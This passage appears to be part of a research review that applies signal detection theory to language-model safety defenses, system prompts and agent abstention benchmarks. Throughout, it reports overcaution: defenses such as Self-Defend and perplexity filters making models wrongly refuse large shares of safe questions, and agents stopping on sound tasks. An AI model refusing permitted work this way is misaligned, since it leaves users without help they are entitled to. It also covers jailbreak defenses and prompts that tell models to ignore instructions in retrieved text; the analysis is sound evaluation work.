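Partial refusals are the hardest results to interpret. For DeepSeek, Llama, Phi and Qwen, the "partial" column seems to include full refusals. On Qwen with one defense, the partial and full columns add up to 106%. For Gemma and Mistral, the columns appear to be separate. It is also unclear whether a partial refusal of an unsafe question counts as acceptance. If it does not, H includes partial refusals but an FA built from full refusals leaves them out, which inflates d′.

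Counting every kind of refusal on the safe questions lowers d′ for all five models but mostly preserves the pattern. The change in d′ under Self-Reminder becomes −0.32 for DeepSeek, −0.18 for Mistral, −0.39 for Phi and +0.35 for Qwen. Llama's change goes from −0.03 to +0.20, which is still within its error.

### The defense that blocked the most

Zhang and colleagues name Self-Defend, which has the model check a request for harm before answering it, as the strongest of the eleven defenses. It is clearly the strongest on unsafe acceptance alone, but counting refusals of safe questions changes that assessment.

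| Model | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% → 98.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% | 3.10 → 3.12 | 0.11 → −0.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 85.0% → 99.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% | 2.44 → 2.52 | 0.18 → −1.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.9% → 100% | 6.4% → 53.2% | 2.75 → 2.73 | 0.15 → −1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.9% → 91.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% | 2.40 → 2.16 | 0.29 → −0.29 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.5% → 98.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 2.89 → 2.46 | 0.96 → −0.83 |
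| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 72.0% → 99.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% | 3.23 → 1.46 | 1.03 → −1.60 |

On Llama, Qwen and Gemma, Self-Defend seems to shift the threshold and change almost nothing else. The Gemma figure depends on the log-linear correction, because the model refused all 200 unsafe questions. The model's true H could be as low as about 98.5%, in which case d′ would have fallen to 2.1.

On Mistral, d′ drops by 1.78 ± 0.45. The defended model refused four-fifths of the safe questions in XSTest and two-thirds of ordinary queries. The drop suggests a collapse of discrimination, although this result depends on the equal-spread assumption more than any other in the table, because FA moved so far. A pure threshold shift along a curve with a slope of 0.49 would produce the same two points. Cacioli's slopes for trivia questions were as low as 0.52, so a shift remains possible. The defense would be equally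 poor in practice either way, because users who ask safe questions would meet the same refusals.

### The other defenses

The next table shows the changes averaged over the models with usable data. The averages cover slightly different sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defense | What it does | Models | Mean change in d′ | Range | Mean change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
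| Llama Guard | A second model checks the answer | 3 | −0.05 | −0.17 to +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Self-Reminder | Safety text around the request | 5 | −0.15 | −0.61 to +0.43 | −0.10 |
| PriorityGoal | Long instruction about safety | 5 | −0.17 | −0.48 to +0.16 | −0.48 |
| Intention Analysis | The model works out the user's intent first | 5 | −0.22 | −0.53 to +0.03 | −0.55 |
| In-Context Defense | Safe examples in the prompt | 5 | −0.29 | −0.87 to +0.09 | −0.16 |
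| SmoothLLM | Several altered copies of the request | 6 | −0.36 | −0.66 to 0.00 | −0.25 |
| Self-Defend | The model examines the request first | 6 | −0.40 | −1.78 to +0.07 | −1.47 |
| Self-Paraphrase | The model rewords the request first | 6 | −0.41 | −0.71 to −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Self-Exam | The model reviews its own answer | 6 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.17 | −0.36 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 6 | −0.84 | −1.44 to −0.46 | −0.46 |
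| Retokenization | Splits words into different pieces | 6 | −1.09 | −1.47 to −0.51 | −0.42 |

Every average change in d′ is negative. Only nine of the 59 pairs show a rise in d′, and the largest is Self-Reminder's on Qwen. In 22 pairs, d′ fell by more than twice the standard error, while no rise was that large.

These results probably make the defenses look worse than they are. Many of the defenses target disguised or garbled attacks, but XSTest's unsafe questions are short and in plain English. A defense that works by scrambling an attack has nothing to scramble in these questions, so it can only make the results worse. Mistral and Phi also start with very high thresholds, since they refused only one and two safe questions, respectively. If the true slope is below 1, as Cacioli found for trivia, any defense that lowers such a threshold will seem to lower d′ too.

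PriorityGoal, the defense most similar to Self-Reminder, cut unsafe acceptance from 18.1% to 7.5% on DeepSeek but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on Llama. Llama's refusal rate on safe questions is one of the missing values, so we can't tell whether its threshold for refusing rose or it became worse at distinguishing unsafe questions from safe ones.

The perplexity filter lowered unsafe acceptance by at most 3.5 points on any model and raised refusals of safe questions by 10 to 14 points. On all six models, refusing questions at random would have blocked more unsafe ones at the same rate of wrongful refusals. That result is hard to explain, because XSTest's unsafe questions are small edits of its safe ones, and a filter for strange-looking text should treat the two sets much alike. The filter also refused 43% to 45% of ordinary queries. Zhang and colleagues still recommend it as a default for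 general-purpose assistants, mainly because it hardly affected accuracy on mathematics and knowledge tests, which did not detect the refusals.

### A safety prompt on GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large

Cui and colleagues used OR-Bench to test a system prompt on four models. The prompt, which originally came with Llama 2, asks the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now of historical interest, but OR-Bench's toxic and hard benign sets are both larger than XSTest's.

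The paper plots the results and gives approximate increases for two of the models. Without the system prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, released in January 2024, refused 62.1% of toxic prompts and 12.7% of hard benign prompts. With the system prompt, those rates rose by around 35 and 55 points, to about 97% and 68%.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 release | 94.7% | 57.4% | 1.43 | −0.90 |
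| June 2023 release | 92.1% | 38.4% | 1.71 | −0.56 |
| January 2024 release | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| January 2024 release with safety prompt | about 97% | about 68% | about 1.4 | about −1.2 |

Between March 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI greatly reduced wrongful refusals, but d′ was almost the same at the end as at the start. The safety prompt reversed that reduction and pushed the threshold below its March level. If each reported increase is off by up to two points, the last d′ could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.0, because H is so close to 100% that small errors in it change d′ substantially. A "pure shift" is the simplest reading of these numbers, but a slope below 1 would also allow for some real improvement.

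The same prompt worked better on Mistral Large. Its refusal rate rose by around 20 points on toxic prompts, from 72.8% to about 92.8%, and by around 10 points on hard benign prompts, from 9.7% to about 19.7%. That moves d′ from 1.91 to 2.31 and c from 0.35 to −0.30. With the same allowance for rounding, d′ rises by between 0.2 and 0.6. A shift in criterion alone could explain this rise only if the zROC slope were about 1.9.

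Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B also refused more of both toxic and benign prompts, but the paper gives no figures for them. It also gives no figures for its tests of other defenses on GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B. In those tests, including safe examples in the prompt produced the most refusals of both toxic and benign prompts, while SmoothLLM raised both slightly.

### The 0.89 correlation across models

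Across 32 models with no system prompt, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal rates on toxic prompts and on hard benign ones. They concluded that for most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

A correlation this strong means that the models that refused the most toxic prompts were usually the ones that refused the most benign prompts. It would arise if all 32 models had the same discrimination and differed only in threshold, but it can also arise when discrimination varies, because ranks ignore the size of the differences. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 each refused 12.7% of the hard benign prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo refused 96.5% of the toxic prompts and GPT-3.5 refused 62.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's d′ is 2.95, about twice that of GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus has a d′ of only 0.73 on the same prompts.

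Some of this spread comes from how the team built the hard set, since Claude 3 Opus was one of the models whose refusals the team used to select its requests. Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard set but 9.0% of the full set of 80,000 requests. Using the full set as the benign requests would raise the model's d′ from 0.73 to 3.4.

The correlation also compares different models, so it cannot show what happens when someone adds a prompt to one model. Comparisons of the same model with and without a prompt are better evidence, but the results for GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large conflict.

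Nakao and Takemoto found no such correlation among the 72 models in their hospital robot study. Violations and over-refusals correlated at −0.10, whereas a trade-off would make the figure strongly negative. The correlation was strongly negative within single families, at −0.89 for seven Claude models and −0.82 for seven Gemini models. A collection of models shows a strong trade-off when thresholds vary more than discrimination does, so these results make sense if successive models from one developer differ more in threshold, while models from different developers differ widely in discrimination.

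### XSTest's own system-prompt tests

The first XSTest results, also from 2023, included two models with and without a safety prompt. Röttger and colleagues labeled every response by hand, with two annotations each, so these rates are more reliable than those from automatic judges.

| Model | H | FA | d′ | c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97.5% → 99.5% | 14.0% → 38.0% | 3.04 → 2.88 | −0.44 → −1.14 | −0.16 ± 0.41 |
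| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 23.5% → 87.5% | 0.8% → 9.6% | 1.69 → 2.46 | 1.57 → 0.08 | +0.77 ± 0.32 |

Llama 2 used the system prompt that Cui and colleagues later tried on other models. Without it, the model already refused nearly every unsafe question, so the prompt mainly added wrongful refusals. These rose for all ten types of safe question. On the z scale, the increases ranged from about 0.6 for figures of speech to 1.5 for definitions, but with only 25 questions per type, these differences between types could be chance. A single threshold shift across all types fits the data well.

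Mistral shows the clearest gain in these tables. The model's developer had released it without moderation and later supplied a "guardrail" prompt, which nearly quadrupled H. Counting partial refusals as refusals raises the gain slightly, to 0.91. A pure shift could explain the gain only if the slope were at least 1.7. Self-Reminder barely affected the later Mistral v0.3 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the gain may depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

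Röttger and colleagues criticized both prompts, calling the method crude and inconsistent. With its guardrail prompt, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but readily justified it against trans and disabled people. With its system prompt, Llama 2 refused any question that mentioned Hitler, though without the prompt it could explain why Germany invaded Poland. A model can get better on average at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and still make arbitrary errors like these.

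### The hospital robot

The robot study tested Self-Reminder on newer models, but it yields less information about d′. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a benign one of similar length and structure, so the two sets are well matched. Violations fell in 15 of the 17 models that received the reminder. Over-refusal rose in nine, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

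The paper does not give the average over-refusal rate for these 17 models, so d′ cannot be calculated for the group. The average fall in violations, from 90.1% to 84.6%, corresponds to a rise of about 0.27 in z(H). If that rise were a pure shift, and the models began near the 11.9% average for all 72, over-refusal would have risen to about 18%. The even split between rises and falls in over-refusal does not suggest a consistent increase. This is weak evidence for a small gain in discrimination, and a test with 17 very different models could easily have missed a six-point change.

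It is easier to bound d′ for medgemma-4b-it, the one extreme case. Its wrongful refusals jumped to 96.3% while its violation rate stayed above 70%, so d′ fell from at most 0.6 to at most −2.4. A negative d′ means that the model refused benign instructions more often than harmful ones, and a value this low is hard to believe as a measure of how well the model distinguishes the two. Part of the explanation may be that some harmful instructions ask the robot to neglect somebody, for example by ignoring an alarm, so a robot that does nothing has obeyed. But the two categories where this is most likely, delayed emergency response and discriminatory care, make up only 60 of the 270 instructions.

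### Reminders on diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and fills in many positions at once over repeated passes, whereas most language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested defenses on three diffusion models, using 180 safe XSTest questions and three sets of ordinary tasks in science, mathematics and programming.

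RPO (robust prompt optimization) appends a fixed string found by an automatic search. On the model LLaDA-8B, Self-Reminder raised refusals on the ordinary tasks from zero to 0.9%, and RPO raised them to 0.2%. The increases were larger on XSTest, where refusals rose from 12.2% to 20.6% with Self-Reminder (8 points) and to 28.3% with RPO (16 points).

The study also includes direct harmful requests from HarmBench. The share that did not get a harmful answer provides an H to pair with these rates.

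| Model and defense | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, none | 86.1% | 12.2% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| LLaDA-8B, Self-Reminder | 97.2% | 20.6% | 2.74 | −0.55 |
| LLaDA-8B, RPO | 95.6% | 28.3% | 2.27 | −0.56 |
| LLaDA-1.5, none | 88.3% | 10.0% | 2.47 | 0.05 |
| LLaDA-1.5, Self-Reminder | 98.3% | 20.6% | 2.95 | −0.65 |
| LLaDA-1.5, RPO | 95.0% | 28.3% | 2.22 | −0.54 |

RPO shifted c with almost no change in d′ on the first model, and slightly lowered d′ on the second. Self-Reminder, a readable safety instruction, moved c by about as much as RPO's optimized string, but it refused fewer safe questions and blocked more harmful requests. It raised d′ by 0.49 ± 0.28 on the first model and 0.48 ± 0.31 on the second. The two results are not independent, because LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA-8B with some further training.

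On the third model, Dream-7B, the XSTest refusal rate was 28.3% with no defense, 27.5% with Self-Reminder and 58.0% with RPO. Dream gave no harmful answers to the direct requests in any of the three conditions, so d′ cannot show whether either defense helped there.

Hazimeh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaDA-8B's internal representation of the prompt. It raised H on the direct requests to 98.9% and left XSTest refusals at 12.2%, which puts d′ at 3.45. The representation evidently contains much more information for distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts than the model used when given the reminder.

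### Shifts, gains and losses

These studies contain eleven comparisons in which d′ can be computed with and without a reminder or safety system prompt. The last column gives the slope needed to explain each result by a threshold shift alone.

| Model | Added text | Change in d′ | Change in c | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Reminder | −0.03 ± 0.28 | −0.46 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Llama 2 prompt | −0.01 ± 0.13 | −1.59 | 1.0 |
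| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 prompt | −0.16 ± 0.41 | −0.70 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral guardrail | +0.77 ± 0.32 | −1.49 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large | Llama 2 prompt | +0.41 ± 0.12 | −0.65 | 1.9 |
| LLaDA-8B | Self-Reminder | +0.49 ± 0.28 | −0.59 | 2.4 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Self-Reminder | +0.48 ± 0.31 | −0.70 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | Self-Reminder | +0.43 ± 0.26 | +0.36 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Self-Reminder | −0.29 ± 0.22 | −0.04 | none |
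| Phi-3.5-mini | Self-Reminder | −0.61 ± 0.33 | −0.25 | none |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Self-Reminder | −0.24 ± 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

If slopes between 0.5 and 1.5 are plausible, three comparisons fit a pure threshold shift, five show a gain and three show a loss. Most of these labels are provisional, because only the gains on Mistral 7B v0.1 and Mistral Large are more than twice their standard errors, and the standard error for Mistral Large doesn't account for rounding in the source. Neither gain would be significant if the true slope were 1.5. The threshold moved in a much more consistent direction, with wrongful refusals rising in ten of the eleven comparisons. The median change is −0.01 in d′ and −0.59 in c.

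All eleven comparisons use harmful requests in plain language, whereas Xie and colleagues designed the reminder to counter jailbreaks. Hazimeh and colleagues also ran eight kinds of attack in the diffusion study, which provides some evidence on jailbreaks. On LLaDA-8B, the reminder raised z(FA) on XSTest by 0.34. With equal spread, a pure shift would also have raised z(H) by 0.34 for every attack. Instead, z(H) rose by between 0.27 and about 3.4, and by more than 0.34 for seven of the eight attacks. On Dream-7B, average attack success fell from 44.3% to 13.9% with no increase in XSTest refusals.

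This is the best support for the discrimination hypothesis in any of the published tables, but there are two other possible explanations. An attack that puts every request into the same template may give them all similar scores, so that even a small threshold shift turns many answers into refusals. The slope would then be very steep, up to about 10 for the attack with the largest change. The reminder might also make the model more likely to refuse any request in that template, whether or not it is harmful. Testing this would require counting refusals of benign requests in the same templates, but the study's benign sets contain only ordinary tasks and plain XSTest questions.

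## Controlled experiments that vary only the system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth designed their experiment to separate discrimination from the refusal threshold, unlike most of the studies behind those tables, which also tried only a few safety texts each. They wrote 72 system prompts, gave each model the same requests under every prompt, and calculated d′ and c from the refusals of 13 models.

### Seventy-two system prompts

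The prompts belong to eight families, each of which sets a different priority:

- Answer prompts ask for direct help whenever it is safe.
- Refuse prompts put preventing harm ahead of completing the task.
- Clarify prompts ask the model to resolve unclear intent before it proceeds.
- Evidence prompts tell it not to guess when information is missing.
- Safe Help prompts ask for a safe version of the task where one exists.
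- Hierarchy prompts put system instructions above the user's.
- Source Isolation prompts tell the model to ignore instructions inside quoted or retrieved text.
- Transform prompts ask it to summarize or classify a text without obeying it.

Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague prompt only names the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt states when the priority applies, and the third level adds a fallback for uncertain cases. The vague and explicit Refuse prompts are the closest to Self-Reminder.

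The signal detection analysis uses 600 harmful requests (400 from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest) and XSTest's 250 safe questions. Ten open-weight models responded to all 850 prompts. The analysis pools the three wordings to compute one d′ and one c for each combination of model, family and clarity level, for 312 values of each.

Gupta and Tanwisuth then used partial η² to estimate how much each factor contributed. Partial η² is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

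| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The choice of model affects both measures far more than the prompt does. Among the ten open-weight models, average d′ ranges from 0.98 for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B.

Refuse prompts had the lowest average c, at .302, and Answer prompts had the highest, at .553. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts. The difference is modest in practice. For a model with the study's average d′ of about 2.37, switching from Answer to Refuse prompts would raise H from 74% to 81% and FA from 4.1% to 6.9%.

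Clearer prompts also lowered the threshold. Average c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). However, models may have refused more because more of the prompts mentioned refusing, rather than because the prompts were clearer. None of the vague prompts mentions refusing, but in seven of the eight families at least one fallback prompt does.

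The paper gives an average d′ for only three families: 2.46 for Answer, 2.28 for Clarify and 2.25 for Evidence. Answer prompts are the least like a safety reminder, yet they had the highest average of the three. Since the design is balanced, the other five families, including Refuse, must average about 2.40. Answer's leads of 0.18 over Clarify and 0.21 over Evidence were significant, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference that large between any two families.

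Partial η² exaggerates the contrast between c and d′ because it uses squared differences. A change of 0.25 in c moves z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25 each, whereas a change of 0.21 in d′ moves them by about 0.10 each, in opposite directions. By this measure, prompt family moved the threshold roughly two and a half times as far as it moved discrimination.

### Small samples and mixed benchmarks

The study tested the three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each, all from XSTest. Gemini's average d′ of 4.08 is the highest in the study, but the open-weight models' values come from a different and much larger set of requests.

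In response, Gupta and Tanwisuth repeat the analysis on two subsets. The first includes only the ten models that answered all 850 requests, and the second includes all 13 models but only 28 requests that every model received.

| Subset | Family, d′ | Family, c | Clarity, d′ | Clarity, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models, all available requests | .080 | .286 | .014 | .188 |
| Ten models, 850 requests | .063 | .360 | .002 | .260 |
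| All 13 models, same 28 requests | .060 | .215 | .013 | .098 |

The pattern holds in both subsets and is stronger among the ten models with full data, so the small samples did not cause it. The 28-request check is a weak measure of individual models because it includes only eight unsafe requests, and one changed answer among them moves H by 12.5 points.

That check also helps with another weakness. In the full set, two-thirds of the harmful requests come from HarmBench and every benign one comes from XSTest, so a model could score well partly by responding to differences between the benchmarks that are unrelated to harm. For instance, a quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material, which has no close counterpart among XSTest's safe questions. The 28 shared requests all come from XSTest, which rules out such differences, and the threshold still moved more than discrimination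 did.

### Six response types

Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types because dividing them only into refusals and non-refusals hides much of the prompts' effect. The last two columns show how common each type was under the prompt family meant to produce it and under the other seven prompt families.

| Response type | What the model does | Intended family | Other families |
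|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Answers or carries out the request | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| Refusal | Declines without a concrete alternative | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Clarification | Asks for information before acting | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Safe help | Limits or declines the unsafe part and offers a safe alternative | 6.75% | 2.77% |
| Hierarchy preservation | States that a higher-priority instruction prevails | 9.12% | 1.32% |
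| Source isolation | Treats quoted or retrieved text as material, not as instructions | 0.96% | 0.23% |

Every family of prompts made its target response type more common, but none came close to guaranteeing it. Clarify prompts had the largest gain in percentage points, yet they produced clarifying questions less than half the time. These shares are weak evidence about harmful requests in particular, because three-quarters of the items come from IHEval, a benchmark about conflicting instructions.

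The categories affect d′ because only the second row counts as refusal. If a model answers a harmful request with a question, that counts as a miss. Declining and suggesting something safer also counts as a miss, because the labeling rules rank safe help above refusal.

Suppose a model withholds harmful content on 90% of harmful requests, but in a sixth of those cases it asks a question or offers a safe alternative instead of refusing. This scoring rule doesn't count those responses as refusals, so the recorded H is 75%. With an FA of 5%, d′ drops from 2.93 to 2.32 and c rises from 0.18 to 0.49, although the model gave out no more harmful content. Clarify and Evidence prompts, which had the two lowest reported values of d′, both tell the model to ask questions, so the rule may explain their apparent disadvantage against Answer prompts. The Refuse prompts with a fallback also tell the model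 to ask a question when intent is unclear, so the rule could hide a real improvement there.

The labels are uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the 13 models, judged each response three times without seeing the request. A human rater agreed with the final label on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%). The labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help.

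The d′ analysis depends only on whether a response is a refusal. The paper's breakdown of the disagreements implies that the rater and the judge differed on this for 10 to 14 of the 105 responses, so they agreed on 87% to 90%. That is well above 68.6%, but all 105 responses came from the frontier models, so nobody has checked the labels for the ten models that supply most of the data.

### What the comparison leaves out

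The main analysis compares system prompts only with each other. Gupta and Tanwisuth also ran every model without a system prompt, but they left those results out of the statistical model because an absent prompt has no clarity level. The result is therefore about how a system prompt is worded, and only indirectly about whether to add one.

The statistical model also assumes that a prompt family has the same effect on every model. If Refuse prompts raised d′ for some models and lowered it for others, these effects would partly cancel and the remaining variation would count as noise. In the published tables, Self-Reminder appeared to help some models and hurt others. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the differences in d′ varied between models.

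Finally, the harmful requests do not use jailbreaks. The experiment is good evidence that, for ordinary requests, prompt wording mainly moves the refusal threshold, but it does not test whether reminders help against disguised attacks.

### Deciding to act is a different decision

Two other studies from 2026 apply signal detection theory to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They examine when a model should act, a decision that resembles whether to refuse a request but depends on different evidence. A model should refuse a request if answering it would help somebody do harm. In the agent studies, the user usually means well, and the reason to hold back is that the action would be useless, impossible, based on a guess or hard to undo. A clarifying question is often the right response.

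Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, built a test called FlipAct in which a rule computes the strength of the evidence. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, then asks whether using the tool is wise. The situation has a value v, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by an amount μ in direction δ, which is +1 or −1. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the situation to the goal:

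ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

A very dry room has v = −2, so a humidifier that adds 2 gives ΔU = 2 and the right answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 gives ΔU = −3. The humidifier is a bad choice in a wet room, so the right answer depends on both the room and what the tool does.

The team put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models and fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

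σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The steepness a corresponds to d′, and the crossing point τ, where the model answers yes half the time, corresponds to c. Because yes means act, a cautious model has a high τ, whereas a model that is cautious about harmful requests has a low c.

Within model families, *a* mostly rose with model size. It also correlated with d′, at about 0.7, on three of four existing benchmarks that test decisions about when to act. The crossing point was less predictable. Two versions of Mistral-Small-24B, the same size but released months apart, had crossing points of +2.18 and −1.10.

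Models responded to the sign of the evidence but ignored its size, which made the graded scale less useful. The median model said yes to 43% of questions at ΔU = +1 and 46% at +3. For 9 of the 21 models with the best-determined crossing points, the smoothed rate of yes answers never reached one half, so their τ comes from the fitted curve rather than an observed crossing. Dong and colleagues rely only on the sign and ranking of τ. They also tested 16 models with reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that the apparent caution of four models was a preference for the word "no".

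### Moving the threshold by other means

Dong and colleagues also tried to change the threshold, τ, and discrimination, a, separately, using methods other than prompts. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, where steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. This lowered τ by 1.0 to 4.4 on the seven-point evidence scale. No model showed a significant change in a, although the data could rule out a meaningful change for only two of the four. Training on the correct answers raised a in all four models but also brought τ close to zero, so neither method changed discrimination alone.

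The imitation-trained models also acted more readily on six other benchmarks. d′ can be misleading, as it was on QuestBench, which tests whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. There, the d′ of Qwen3-8B rose by 0.72, while the area under its ROC curve fell by 0.01. The untrained model's ROC slope was 1.42, and a pure threshold shift of the observed size along such a curve would raise d′ by about 0.68, so almost all of the apparent gain comes from the equal-spread assumption. The same model's slopes on four other benchmarks ranged from 0.80 to 1.15.

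Their data also show that a model's readiness to act is not a single trait. Across 18 models, τ had almost no correlation with c on three of the four existing benchmarks. In three models, a steering vector kept more than two-thirds of its effect on tool use after the team removed the part that overlapped with refusal. These results give little reason to expect a model's threshold for acting to match its threshold for refusing.

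The response options also affect c. JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a c of −1.15 when it judged only whether to call a tool. When the options were to call the tool, ask a question or decline, c rose to +0.02, because JEV selected the question option in most of the cases where a call was wrong. Gupta and Tanwisuth's models could always ask a question, so their values of c may also depend on that option.

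### Restraint clauses for agents

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. Stopping counts as a hit on the changed task and as a false alarm on the sound one. A clarifying question counts as stopping, which is the opposite of Gupta and Tanwisuth's rule.

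Across 17 models, d′ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models differed from older ones in several ways:

| Models | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 1.49 → 2.06 | 0.85 → 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 1.46 → 1.73 | 0.29 → 0.01 |

DeepSeek's newer model discriminates about as well as its predecessor but is more inclined to act. GPT-5.5 has a higher d′ than GPT-5.4 but stopped correctly on fewer tasks (61% against 68%) because its threshold favors acting. The models in the Gemini and Claude rows differ in size as well as generation, so the differences in their results may not be due to generation.

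Liu and colleagues also added one of two clauses to the system prompt of every task. The mild clause allows the agent to ask a question or decline if it cannot complete the request correctly or a detail is unclear. The strong clause requires the agent to check that the request is unambiguous, consistent and achievable with its tools, and to stop if any check fails. In the table below, H is calculated from the published d′ and c, and the last column gives the ROC slope at which a threshold shift alone would explain the change from having no clause.

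| Model | Clause | H | FA | d′ | c | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 46% | 5.4% | 1.49 | 0.85 | |
| | Mild | 67% | 9.9% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| | Strong | 76% | 11.5% | 1.90 | 0.24 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 46% | 7.6% | 1.32 | 0.76 | |
| | Mild | 62% | 14.5% | 1.35 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| | Strong | 69% | 9.5% | 1.80 | 0.40 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 80% | 18.8% | 1.73 | 0.01 | |
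| | Mild | 89% | 29.1% | 1.79 | −0.34 | 1.2 |
| | Strong | 94% | 40.7% | 1.77 | −0.65 | 1.1 |

Opus fits the threshold hypothesis almost exactly. It was already cautious, and the strong clause made it stop on two-fifths of the tasks it should have completed. The share of pairs in which it handled both tasks correctly fell from 59% to 51%, while Gemini's rose from 40% to 63%.

On DeepSeek, the strong clause produced more correct stops and fewer wrongful ones than the mild clause. A threshold shift alone would have moved both in the same direction, whatever the slope. This comparison is close to the control proposed earlier, in which a reminder must outperform a plainer instruction at the same false-alarm rate. The gain of 0.45 in d′ is a little over twice its approximate standard error, estimated from the confidence interval for the run without a clause. Gemini's gain is less certain because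 the team ran it through a different service when they added the clauses.

A system prompt can therefore improve discrimination, at least for this kind of decision. But Liu and colleagues knew the benchmark's categories when they wrote the strong clause, and it lists the faults the agent should look for. An agent can also use its tools to gather more evidence about those faults before deciding, whereas a chat model deciding whether to refuse usually has only the conversation to go on. Self-Reminder contains no list of checks, so in that respect it is closer to the mild clause, which mostly just moved the threshold on DeepSeek and Opus.

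## Evidence from inside the model

Refusal rates show how a prompt changes a model's behavior, but not where in the model the change happens. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their system prompts change how a model represents a request or how it decides to respond. Researchers who have a model's weights can investigate this more directly by examining its hidden states, the lists of thousands of numbers that the model computes for each token of the prompt at each layer. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these lists to test what information they contain.

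### What safety prompts move

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, give two possible explanations for why safety prompts work. The prompts may help models recognize harmful queries they would otherwise miss, or they may make models more likely to refuse queries they already recognize as harmful.

For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote pairs of "How to" questions built on the same verb, such as disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. The team kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions of nearly equal average length. Eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, all now old, received every question without a safety prompt and with each of three prompts: the Llama 2 system prompt, a similar one from Mistral and a shortened Llama 2 version. The analysis then had four steps:

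1. Record the hidden state of the last input token in the final layer. The model computes the first word of its answer from this state.
2. Reduce all the recorded states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. This gives a flat map of the questions under all four conditions.
3. Fit a line on the map that separates harmful questions from harmless ones.
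4. Sample 20 responses to each question, and fit a second line that separates the points the model often refuses from those it rarely refuses. The direction perpendicular to this line is the refusal direction.

Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate on the map without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. All three prompts moved both groups in similar directions, usually toward refusal. In the picture of two bell curves, shifting both curves to the right has the same effect as moving the cut to the left. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected the first explanation and accepted the second.

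This is good evidence for a threshold shift, but it has gaps. The team judged separation by eye rather than measuring it. The maps kept only 23% to 55% of the variation in the hidden states, depending on the model. The movement toward refusal was also more pronounced for harmful questions. If they moved farther than harmless ones, d′ would rise.

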